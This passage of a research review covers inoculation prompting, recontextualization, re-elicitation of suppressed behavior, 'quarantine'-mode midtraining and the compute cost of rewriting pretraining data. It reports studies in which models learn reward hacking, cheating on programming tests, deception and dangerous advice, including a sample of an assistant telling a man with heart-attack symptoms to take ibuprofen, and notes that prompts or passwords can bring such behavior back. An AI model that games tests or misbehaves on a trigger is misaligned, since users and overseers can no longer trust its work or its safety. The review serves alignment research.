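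In another experiment, a model told to love owls wrote lists of random numbers, and a second model trained on those lists named the owl as its favorite animal 25% of the time, up from about 10%. Training the second model with an instruction to love owls prevented the increase, and so did an instruction to hate them, but an instruction to love birds did not. This result is harder to explain by the meaning of the instructions, because the word "owl" seems to have mattered more than the attitude toward owls.

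### Why a request might protect the model's default

Tan and colleagues propose that an instruction works by making the training text less surprising. When a model gives the correct next token a probability of p, training pushes that token's score up in proportion to 1 − p. Without an instruction, a model might give the first word of a Spanish answer a probability of 0.01, so the push is 0.99. With an instruction to speak Spanish, the probability might already be 0.9, and the push falls to 0.1. Training then does little to make Spanish the model's default. The capital letters remain surprising, so the model still learns to use them.

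If this is right, an instruction should work only if the model already associates it with the behavior. Tan and colleagues tested this by first teaching Qwen2.5-7B to answer in German when told "You are Alice" and in Spanish when told "You are Bob." They then trained it on German answers with the Alice prompt. The model still answered in Spanish as Bob. When they skipped the first stage, it answered in German as Bob too. In a similar experiment with capitals, the learned association was less effective than a plain instruction.

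Wichers and colleagues give a simple mathematical version in an appendix. For any trait, let B be its level before training without the instruction, R its level before training with the instruction, and D its level in the training data. They assume that training with the instruction brings the trait to level D. The level without the instruction then becomes

B after training = B + k × (D − R)

where k is the share of the change that carries over from prompts with the instruction to prompts without it.

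Suppose a model scores 5 out of 100 for harassment, the training replies score 80, and k is 1. Ordinary training has no instruction, so R is also 5 and the model ends at 5 + (80 − 5) = 80. If an instruction raises the model's score to 70 before training, R is 70 and the model ends at 5 + (80 − 70) = 15. If the instruction raises the score above 80, the formula predicts that the model will end up less abusive than it started.

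The formula also shows how inoculation can suppress a good trait. Suppose the same developer wants empathy, which starts at 20 and reaches 80 in the data. If the instruction also raises empathy to 70, the model ends at only 30. Wichers and colleagues found such a case with GPT-4.1 mini. An instruction to be playful stopped the model from learning playfulness, but also from learning empathy, apparently because playful answers tend to be warm. In another test, an instruction to be brief stopped the model from learning brevity but let it learn playfulness. Across 32 comparisons of this kind, k was close to 1.

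This suggests a way to choose an instruction with little compute, by trying several on the untrained model and keeping the one that elicits the most unwanted behavior. The correlation between how strongly an instruction elicited the behavior before training and how well it protected against it afterward was 0.90 for the restaurant reviews, 0.69 for the Reddit replies, and 0.57 for both the arithmetic task and a version of the programming task that used Mixtral, a larger model.

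However, the theory doesn't explain the main programming result well. None of the instructions made the untrained Qwen 2 model cheat, probably because it was a base model that didn't follow instructions. R was therefore no higher than B, so the formula predicts no special protection, but the instructions still worked. This may be because the model learned to follow the instruction early in training and benefited from it afterwards.

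It also isn't clear why a warning doesn't work the same way, since warning the model that a false claim follows should make the claim less surprising. A request may work because it presents the behavior as something to do on command, while a warning only describes the text. Training one model on documents with a request and another on the same documents with a warning would test this.

Some descriptive contexts protect a model from emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues found that training on insecure code did not cause it when users said they needed the code for teaching. Tan and colleagues argue that this was inoculation, because the resulting models still wrote insecure code. These models also gave some misaligned answers when the prompt mentioned teaching a cybersecurity class, while the original model did not. A believable reason for the harmful text may therefore work better than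 a disclaimer, but the model can associate its bad behavior with that reason.

### Reinforcement learning and recontextualization

Both founding papers used supervised fine-tuning, in which the training answers are fixed. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own answers. Anthropic's *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (2025) examines how reward hacking learned this way can also lead to broader misalignment.

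Asking for bad behavior during reinforcement learning makes the model produce more of it. Azarbal, Gillioz and colleagues (2025) use a related method they call recontextualization, which generates an answer with one prompt and trains the model on it with another. For example, a model could be asked simply for working code, then trained as if it had been asked for code that only passes the tests. If the model cheated in its answer, it learns to cheat when asked. Tan and colleagues report that the method can reduce this kind of cheating.

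The Safety Pretraining paper uses the same word for educational rewriting, which is nearly the opposite of Azarbal and colleagues' method. Their method keeps the model's answer word for word and changes only the prompt before it.

*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* includes a direct test of inoculation prompting in reinforcement learning. It rewarded a 120-billion-parameter Nvidia Nemotron model for giving dangerous advice on medicine, money and extreme sports. When trained without an instruction, the model gave misaligned answers to nearly every question, including questions unrelated to the training. When trained with an instruction that described it as a misaligned assistant, the model behaved much more safely on average once the instruction was removed, but misalignment still spread in at least one run.

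### The behavior remains reachable

An inoculated model has still learned the unwanted behavior. In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on five sets of harmful advice, each with the instruction that the model was a malicious, evil assistant. On average, the inoculated models gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time with no system prompt at test time and 48.1% of the time with the training instruction.

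Less direct prompts, such as ones about risky advice or unusual tips, also raised the rate of the behavior, which makes the problem more serious than if only the exact instruction brought it back. Kwon and colleagues describe earlier work by Dubiński and colleagues (2026) in which harmless prompts, and even prompts opposite in meaning to the training instruction, had the same effect. Tan and colleagues give one such prompt as "You write insecure code" in their introduction but as "You write secure code" in a later section. The second version would be more worrying because a user could easily write it with good intentions.

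To find out which prompts are dangerous, Kwon and colleagues compared the model's internal activations just before it answered with its average activations on the inoculated training examples. The more similar they were, the more misaligned the answers tended to be, with a rank correlation of 0.89. The correlation was 0.67 when they instead compared the wording of the test prompt with that of the training instruction. When they inoculated against capital letters, the correlations were 0.90 for activations and −0.24 for wording. A developer therefore can't find the risky prompts just by looking for words like those in the instruction. The activations might help, though these are only correlations from two behaviors and one family of models.

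Inoculation can also make a model easier to misuse. In two of the six models that Wichers and colleagues tested, it increased compliance with requests for the unwanted behavior. One of them, Qwen 2.5 7B, also complied more often with harmful requests in general, though this result comes from a single run. Wichers and colleagues suggest adding examples in which the model refuses such requests.

### Inoculating only part of the data

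If every training example carries the instruction, the model never sees an example of good behavior without it. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is why bad behavior reappears and good traits are lost. The paper's method, stratified inoculation, sets aside a few examples that show only the wanted behavior. These clean examples appear under varied ordinary prompts, including some that tell the model not to misbehave. All the other examples carry the usual instruction.

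The researchers tested six combinations of model and traits. In one, the model was meant to learn to write in French but not in capitals. In another, it was meant to learn to give historical context but not dangerous advice about extreme sports. Clean examples made up 5% of each dataset and were repeated to make up 25% of the training.

Compared with ordinary inoculation, stratified inoculation reduced the unwanted behavior in all six cases, and on average the models kept more of the wanted behavior. Emergent misalignment was also lower in all three cases that involved harmful advice. Some of the gain came from repeating the clean examples, but giving those examples ordinary prompts helped further.

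The experiment also includes a rare comparison of inoculation with something like perfect rewriting. The researchers had a clean version of every mixed answer, written for the same request, and they trained one set of models only on the clean versions. Across the full range of ordinary prompts, these models showed less of the unwanted behavior than the models trained with stratified inoculation. But stratified inoculation led to slightly less emergent misalignment. This suggests that a developer with a reliable rewriter would still do better to use it when trying to remove a specific habit. Tan and colleagues also list rewriting as an alternative and cite the Google DeepMind method used on the 4chan posts.

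Sorting errors that left bad examples among the supposedly clean ones substantially increased the unwanted behavior, while errors that added the request to clean examples hardly changed it. An overcautious web classifier like the one in Safety Pretraining would mostly make the second kind of error. But Dymkiewicz and colleagues introduced their errors at random, and a real classifier might consistently miss subtle propaganda.

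They also tried to make the bad behavior harder to recover. They replaced up to half of the bad training answers under the request with clean ones, which reduced the behavior under the same request later, roughly in proportion to the share replaced. In another version, the request applied only when a password was present, and the model misbehaved much less with a wrong password or none. A company could then delete the password from users' messages before the model reads them. The researchers did not search systematically for other prompts that bypass this protection.

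### Teaching the meaning of a new word in midtraining

Ordinary instructions share words and associations with users' prompts, which may be why the behavior still appears in response to them. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* tries to avoid this with an invented token that names a "quarantine" mode. A new token has no associations, and Tan and colleagues' results suggest that a meaningless prompt gives no protection, so the model first has to learn the token's meaning.

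The researchers trained a Nemotron base model with 120 billion parameters on 300 million tokens of synthetic documents and an equal amount of its earlier pretraining data. In the synthetic documents, AI systems in quarantine mode give dangerous advice, deceive people or help malicious users, and a commentary explains that they behave this way only because of the mode. For example, an assistant in quarantine mode tells a man with jaw pain and a heavy left arm to rest and take ibuprofen. A note then explains that the assistant would normally send him to a doctor at once.

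The researchers next trained the model on 200,000 ordinary conversations to make it an assistant. Finally, they fine-tuned it on about 18,000 examples of risky advice, with a system prompt that put it in quarantine mode, and tested it without the token. In some versions, the advice was also written in German, capitals, verse or Shakespearean English, to test whether a harmless style would carry over.

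The model gave risky advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model that had the same system prompts but was never trained on the synthetic documents. On six broader tests of misalignment, the rates were 17% and 41%. The harmless styles still carried over, so some of what the model learned in quarantine mode did generalize.

Ordinary inoculation prompting, which needs no synthetic documents, did better against risky advice and about as well on the broader tests. It also transferred two of the four styles better and the other two about equally well.

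The new token did not prevent leaks either. The next table shows how the model behaved when the system prompt put it in a mode with an ordinary English name.

| Model and system prompt at test time | Risky advice | Broader misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Midtrained model, no mode mentioned | 21% | 17% |
| Midtrained model, "sandbox" mode | 38% | 27% |
| Midtrained model, "simulation" mode | 43% | 33% |
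| Midtrained model, "quarantine" mode | 51% | 37% |
| Model without the synthetic documents, no mode mentioned | 49% | 41% |

The plain word "quarantine" removed nearly all of the protection. None of these prompts had caused misbehavior before the fine-tuning on risky advice. The training prompts used similar phrasing around the token, and the model evidently learned to respond to both the phrasing and the token.

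More synthetic text didn't reliably help. In a separate series of runs, risky advice fell to 26% with 300 million tokens of documents but rose again to 38% with 1.8 billion. The main model used the same amount of data as the 300-million-token run, and their results differed by five percentage points, so the 12-point rise is probably more than chance. The researchers suggest that *Negation Neglect* may explain the rise, because the documents demonstrate bad behavior and then state that it belongs only to quarantine mode. With more documents, the demonstrations may start to outweigh that condition. The same setup failed with a 30-billion-parameter model and gave mixed results with a 550-billion-parameter one.

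Part of the benefit did not depend on what the documents said about unsafe behavior. Models also became less misaligned than the baseline when trained on documents about harmless changes in quarantine mode, such as steering every conversation toward baking, or about a mode that changes nothing. The reduction was about 9 percentage points for risky advice and 13 on the broader tests.

The method had its best result in reinforcement learning. When the researchers rewarded only dangerous advice, the model midtrained on all three kinds of unsafe behavior stayed safe outside quarantine mode in every run, which inoculation prompting did not achieve. When they also rewarded following precise formatting instructions, inoculation prompting did better. The midtrained models learned to associate the formatting instructions with dangerous advice, and misbehaved more when a test question included such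 instructions.

### Requests before harmful web pages

Researchers do not seem to have tested inoculation on harmful pages throughout a web-scale pretraining corpus. The midtraining study prepared a model for later fine-tuning with synthetic documents rather than by attaching requests to real pages. Dymkiewicz and colleagues describe a closer attempt, *Mark, Don't Erase* by Lee, Han and Yun (2026), which ties hazardous knowledge to a special token during continued pretraining. Fine-tuning then teaches the model to answer hazardous questions when the token is present and to refuse them otherwise. Safety Pretraining also marks unsafe text with a warning tag, but the tag isn't a request to produce that text.

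A developer could precede the swine flu post with the request to spread a false rumor and insult nurses, and mask the loss on that request. In principle, the rumor and the insult would then be less surprising to the model, while it would still learn the true sentence about December 1976 as usual. This method doesn't need a rewriter that knows the correct history, but another model would have to identify what was wrong with each page to write a specific request.

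It is unclear whether a prompt that asks for "a false rumor" would stop the model from believing the rumor it is then trained on. The first inoculation papers measured behavior such as harassment and cheating, not belief in false claims. The most encouraging evidence comes from an unpublished experiment by Mayne and colleagues, in which a model did not learn a false claim when the prompt already described it. A general request gives the model much less to copy, so the accusation could still be surprising enough for the model to learn.

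Another difficulty is that a model at the start of pretraining can't understand a request, so the request can't make the page more predictable. A developer could save the flagged pages for midtraining, when the model understands more, but even then a base model may not treat the request as an instruction. Wichers and colleagues also found in preliminary experiments that protection against harassment and cheating may weaken with longer training. Their programming runs lasted only about 50 to 200 steps, far fewer than in a pretraining run.

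The leaks could also be worse for web text than for chat. Few users will write anything like a system prompt about a malicious assistant, but harmful web pages have ordinary features, such as usernames, replies and casual spelling. A model could learn to associate abuse with those features as well as with the request. Pasting an innocent forum thread into a conversation might then bring the behavior back. A test of the method on web pages would therefore need harmless prompts that look like the flagged pages, as well as the usual harmful requests.

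## The compute cost of rewriting and annotating a corpus

Rewriting a page, commenting on it or writing a request that fits it requires a language model to read the page and produce new text. Deleting the page avoids this extra work. The work can take more computing time than training itself if the model being trained is small, but it should add only a few percent if that model is very large.

### The basic formula

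Researchers estimate computation by counting arithmetic operations. A language model needs about two operations per parameter (one multiplication and one addition) for each token it reads or writes. Training takes about six per parameter for each token, because it also requires calculating how to adjust each parameter. *Using Scaling Laws for Data Source Utility Estimation in Domain-Specific Pre-Training* (2025) uses the same two figures to estimate the computation required for synthetic training data.

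Suppose a developer rewrites a share f of a corpus of D tokens. The rewriting model has R parameters and generates r tokens for each input token. The developer then trains a model with N parameters on the whole corpus once.

rewriting = 2 × R × (1 + r) × f × D

training = 6 × N × D

rewriting / training = f × (1 + r) × R / (3 × N)

The length of the corpus cancels out of the formula. For mixture-of-experts models, R and N should count only the parameters used for each token. The formula omits the compute for attention between tokens, which grows with the length of the text, and assumes that rewriting barely changes the size of the corpus.

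Jiang and colleagues estimate that refining a dataset takes, in the worst case, about a third of the operations needed to train on it. The formula gives that result if the rewriter is as large as the trained model, processes every document, and processes each token once. But a rewriter has to read the original and write the new version, so if both are the same length, the share is two thirds. It can be higher still if the rewriter is larger than the trained model, as it was in Trhlik and colleagues' BabyLM experiment.

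### Three estimates

Maini and colleagues used an 8-billion-parameter Llama to produce the 100 billion tokens of SafeWeb, their corpus of educational rewrites. If the source pages were about as long as the rewrites, the model handled 200 billion tokens:

2 × 8 billion × 200 billion = 3.2 × 10²¹ operations

Training a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 600 billion tokens, as Sam and colleagues did with the same data, takes 6.1 × 10²¹ operations. Rewriting therefore takes about half as much compute as training. Minder and colleagues imply that the original SafeLM model trained on roughly a trillion tokens, which would lower the ratio to 31%. Neither figure includes the compute for the refusal dialogues or the moral lessons.

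The share is this high because the rewriter is almost five times the size of the trained model. Now suppose a developer is training a model with 100 billion parameters and uses the same rewriter on 5.5% of the corpus, the share that Minder and colleagues flagged as harmful. With r equal to 1, the formula gives

0.055 × 2 × 8 / (3 × 100) = 0.3%

With a 70-billion-parameter rewriter it would be 2.6%.

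In the third case, Minder and colleagues added first-person reflections to 51.4 million documents. Their generator, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, has 35 billion parameters but uses about 3 billion per token. The documents contain about 55 billion tokens. The generator processed only the text before each insertion point, which averages 55% of a document, or about 30 billion tokens in total. The trained model has 3 billion parameters, and training it on 500 billion tokens took about 9 × 10²¹ operations.

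| What the generator handled | Tokens | Share of training operations |
|---|---|---|
| Web text before the insertion points | 30 billion | 2.0% |
| Reflections that entered the corpus | 2.7 billion | 0.2% |
| Discarded text | 8 billion (assumed) | 0.5% |
| Instructions, repeated for every document | 308 billion | 21% |

The first two rows add up to about 2%. The discarded text is a short analysis and a third-person reflection that the generator wrote for each document but the main training runs did not use. The table is based on the assumption that their combined length was three times that of the reflection the team kept.

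Processing the instructions again for each of the 51.4 million documents would change the estimate most, raising the total from about 2% to 23% of the training operations. Each request included the task description, the full constitution and a set of writing guidelines, roughly 6,000 tokens in total. The average document excerpt was about a tenth as long. For a post as short as the swine flu one, the instructions would be more than a hundred times as long as the text.

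A developer can also write new documents instead of rewriting or annotating existing ones. *Alignment Pretraining* added 5.5 billion tokens of text about well-behaved AI systems to the training data of a 6.9-billion-parameter model. Several models wrote this text, and the largest open ones had 32 billion parameters. Writing all of it with one of those would have taken about 1.5% as many operations as the training, not counting prompts or discarded reasoning.

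### The cost of finding the pages

Before treating harmful pages, the developer has to find them. A scorer with S parameters that reads the whole corpus adds

scoring / training = S / (3 × N)

Scoring takes more compute than rewriting whenever S is greater than f × (1 + r) × R. With a 7-billion-parameter scorer, an 8-billion-parameter rewriter and rewrites as long as their sources, scoring takes more unless the developer rewrites more than 44% of the corpus. In the example with a 100-billion-parameter model, scoring would take 2.3% of the training operations, about eight times as much as rewriting. Scoring would take less compute than rewriting in that example only if the scorer had fewer than 880 million parameters.

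Maini and colleagues scored their data with a small classifier and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. If Qwen processed all 600 billion tokens, scoring took 8.4 × 10²¹ operations, more than the rewriting and more than training a 1.7-billion-parameter model on the same amount of text. Repeating the scoring rubric for every page would add to that total.

Minder and colleagues used only the small classifier that Maini's team had released. They scored a pool of 1.15 trillion tokens in about 579 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for an hour). They saved some work by scoring repeated documents only once within each file. A 7-billion-parameter model would need about 11,000 GPU-hours to read the whole pool, assuming it ran at 40% of the hardware's peak speed.

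Every harmless page that a small classifier flags goes to the rewriter, which wastes computation. One remedy is to have a larger model recheck only the flagged pages. With the 7-billion-parameter scorer and 8-billion-parameter rewriter, this saves computation if the second check clears more than 44% of the flagged text. That seems likely, because when Claude Opus 4.6 rechecked documents that the small classifier had scored 3, the lowest score that counted as harmful, it gave 85% of them a lower score. A 7-billion-parameter model might not judge them as well, but it could clear far fewer and still save computation.

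Scoring isn't a reason to prefer deletion, since a developer who deletes harmful pages has to find them too.

### Why generation takes longer than the formula suggests

The 23% figure for the reflections counts operations, and it greatly understates the GPU time needed to generate them. Minder and colleagues used about 13,012 GPU-hours to generate the reflections, about twice the 6,300 they used to train the 3-billion-parameter model on the same kind of GPU.

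Writing takes more GPU time per token than reading, mainly because a language model writes one token at a time. When the model reads a document, it can process many tokens at once, so the GPU uses each parameter it fetches from memory for all of them. When the model writes, the GPU must fetch the parameters again for each new token.

An 8-billion-parameter model stored at two bytes per parameter takes up 16 gigabytes. Nvidia's H100, a common data center GPU, can read about 3.35 terabytes per second from its memory, enough to go through the whole model about 210 times. Generating a token requires reading the whole model once, so a GPU writing one document at a time can produce at most about 210 tokens per second. That takes 3.4 trillion operations per second, about 0.3% of the chip's peak of 989 trillion.

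Writing many documents at once, called batching, makes better use of the hardware because the GPU can use each parameter it fetches for the whole batch. But the GPU must also store information about every unfinished document, which limits the batch size. In mixture-of-experts models, each token uses only a small part of the model, but different tokens use different parts, so the GPU may have to fetch most of the model for one batch. Minder and colleagues found that Qwen reached only 5% to 15% of peak speed while writing, compared with 39% to 42% when they trained their own models.

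Parameter counts can be a misleading guide to how much compute a generator needs. Minder and colleagues estimated that annotating 102 million documents would take 10,800 GPU-hours with gpt-oss-120b, which has about 120 billion parameters, and 21,900 with the much smaller Qwen model, even after tuning. They still chose Qwen because their judge model accepted a larger share of Qwen's reflections. Kimi K2.5 would have needed about 1.7 million GPU-hours.

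### Measured costs of large projects

Niklaus and colleagues compared the generation costs of four synthetic corpora, including FinePhrase, their own.

| Corpus | Generator | Tokens produced | H100 GPU-hours | Tokens per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmopedia | Mixtral 8x7B | 25 billion | Over 10,000 | Under 2.5 million |
| ReWire | Llama 3.3 70B | 400 billion | About 352,000 | 1.1 million |
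| SYNTH | Fine-tuned models | 80 billion | 4,000 | 20 million |
| FinePhrase | SmolLM2 1.7B | 486 billion | About 14,700 | 33.1 million |

Producing FinePhrase took about six days on 100 GPUs. ReWire took 24 times as much computing time and produced less text. *It's All Training* (2026) reports that producing the final SYNTH corpus took 6,145 GPU-hours. These reported figures come from different setups, so small differences between projects mean little.

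The ReWire rate gives a rougher but more realistic estimate for SafeWeb. If a rewriter's speed is inversely proportional to its size, an 8-billion-parameter model would write about 10 million tokens per GPU-hour, and SafeWeb would take about 10,000 GPU-hours. A training run in Sam and colleagues' study used 32 GPUs for about a week, or roughly 5,400 GPU-hours. Rewriting would therefore take nearly twice as many GPU-hours as training, although it needs only half as many operations. The same correction would raise the estimate for the 100-billion-parameter model from 0.3% to about 1%.

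The formula is better at predicting how the ratio of annotation compute to training compute changes with the size of the trained model. For their smaller experiments, Minder and colleagues used 2,631 GPU-hours to annotate 10 million documents and 790 to train a 1.7-billion-parameter model. Annotation took 3.3 times the GPU-hours of training at that size and 2.1 times for the 3-billion-parameter model, which is about the fall the formula predicts. By the same reasoning, annotating an equal share of the corpus in the same way would add about 6% to the computing time for a 100-billion-parameter model.

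*Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) also found that producing the data takes a smaller share of total compute as the model being pretrained grows. Its method, SynPro, trains a generator with reinforcement learning and uses it to produce text from a small corpus. These two steps took 26.7% of the total GPU-hours for a 400-million-parameter model and 19.2% for a 1.1-billion-parameter one.

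### Prices

A developer can also pay a company for each token that a model reads or writes. *Human or Synthetic?* (2026) gives prices from a July 2026 copy of the pricing page of Groq, which runs open models for customers. Groq charged $0.05 per million input tokens and $0.08 per million output tokens for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. At those prices, rewriting a billion tokens into text of equal length would cost $130, and SafeWeb would cost about $13,000, not counting the instructions given to the model. Groq no longer lists these prices, so they are only a guide.

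Repeated instructions would also account for most of the cost of commentary. If this Llama model had written the reflections, it would have cost about $1,700 to read the web text and write the reflections that the team kept, and another $15,400 to read the instructions 51.4 million times.

Checking the output can cost much more than producing it. *Human or Synthetic?* describes two sets of synthetic examples for post-training. The first cost $15.56 to generate and $1,052.67 to judge, using a 32-billion-parameter model on the examples that passed filtering. For the second, the figures were $12.64 and $2,111.78. The judge cost more per token than the generator and produced far more text.

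Checking the fidelity of rewritten pages could be similarly expensive. That judge costs $0.29 per million input tokens, so reading a billion tokens of rewrites and about a billion tokens of their sources would cost $580, more than four times the price of the rewriting. The judge's written verdicts would cost extra. A developer could limit the cost by using the large judge only on a sample of pages.

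### Ways to reduce the cost

The simplest way to reduce compute is to use a smaller rewriter. Niklaus and colleagues ran experiments that each rephrased about 10.5 billion tokens. The setup that used the least compute took eight GPU-days, and the one that used the most took more than 15 GPU-months. But for harmful pages, the smallest rewriters may lack the knowledge to supply corrections.

Fine-tuning can help a small model with a narrow task. Jiang and colleagues tested this on removing private information. With the same instructions, smaller models found nearly as much private information as Gemini Pro 1.5, but also changed much more text that they should have left alone. Jiang and colleagues report that fine-tuning brings a smaller model close to the quality of a larger one. A fine-tuned rewriter may also need much shorter instructions, because it has learned the task from examples.

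If the instructions must be long, prefix caching avoids processing them again for every page. The software saves the model's intermediate results for the instructions and reuses them whenever a request begins with the same text. For the reflections, this could cut the estimate from 23% of the training operations to under 3%. It would save a smaller share of the time, because the model still has to generate every reflection one token at a time, using the stored results for each token.

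Writing is the slowest part of the work, so a rewriter can save time by writing less. It could mark the harmful passage and write only the replacement, while ordinary software copies the rest of the page. In the swine flu post, it could keep the first sentence and replace the remaining 19 of the 35 words. If the new text is a tenth as long as the page, r falls from 1 to 0.1, which reduces the operations by 45% and the text written by 90%. This works best on long pages with a few harmful sentences, and would save little on a page that is propaganda throughout.

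Better software settings also made a large difference in Minder and colleagues' tests. Storing the parameters of one candidate generator, GLM-4.5-Air, at lower precision cut its cost by nearly a factor of three. Another, GLM-4.7-Flash, ran 2.4 times as fast when each GPU held its own copy of the model instead of sharing one copy among four. Niklaus and colleagues used speculative decoding, in which a fast method guesses several tokens ahead and the model checks them together. This should suit rewriting, because a rewrite often repeats phrases from the source.

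Annotation can also waste computation during training. Minder and colleagues gave each annotated document its own window of 2,048 tokens, but the documents averaged about half that length, so the rest was padding. Partly for this reason, adding reflections in midtraining took 1,900 GPU-hours for the larger model, about three times as many as the stage it replaced. They say that packing several documents into each window would remove most of the extra computation.

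Developers can reuse the generated text. *It's All Training* divides the compute used for its final corpus among four models, and Minder and colleagues used one set of reflections for three versions of their larger model. Other groups can train on SafeWeb without generating it again. But a developer who changes the instructions or the constitution has to regenerate the text, and finding instructions that work takes several attempts. The SYNTH project used 62% of its 16,044 GPU-hours on exploratory work before the final corpus.
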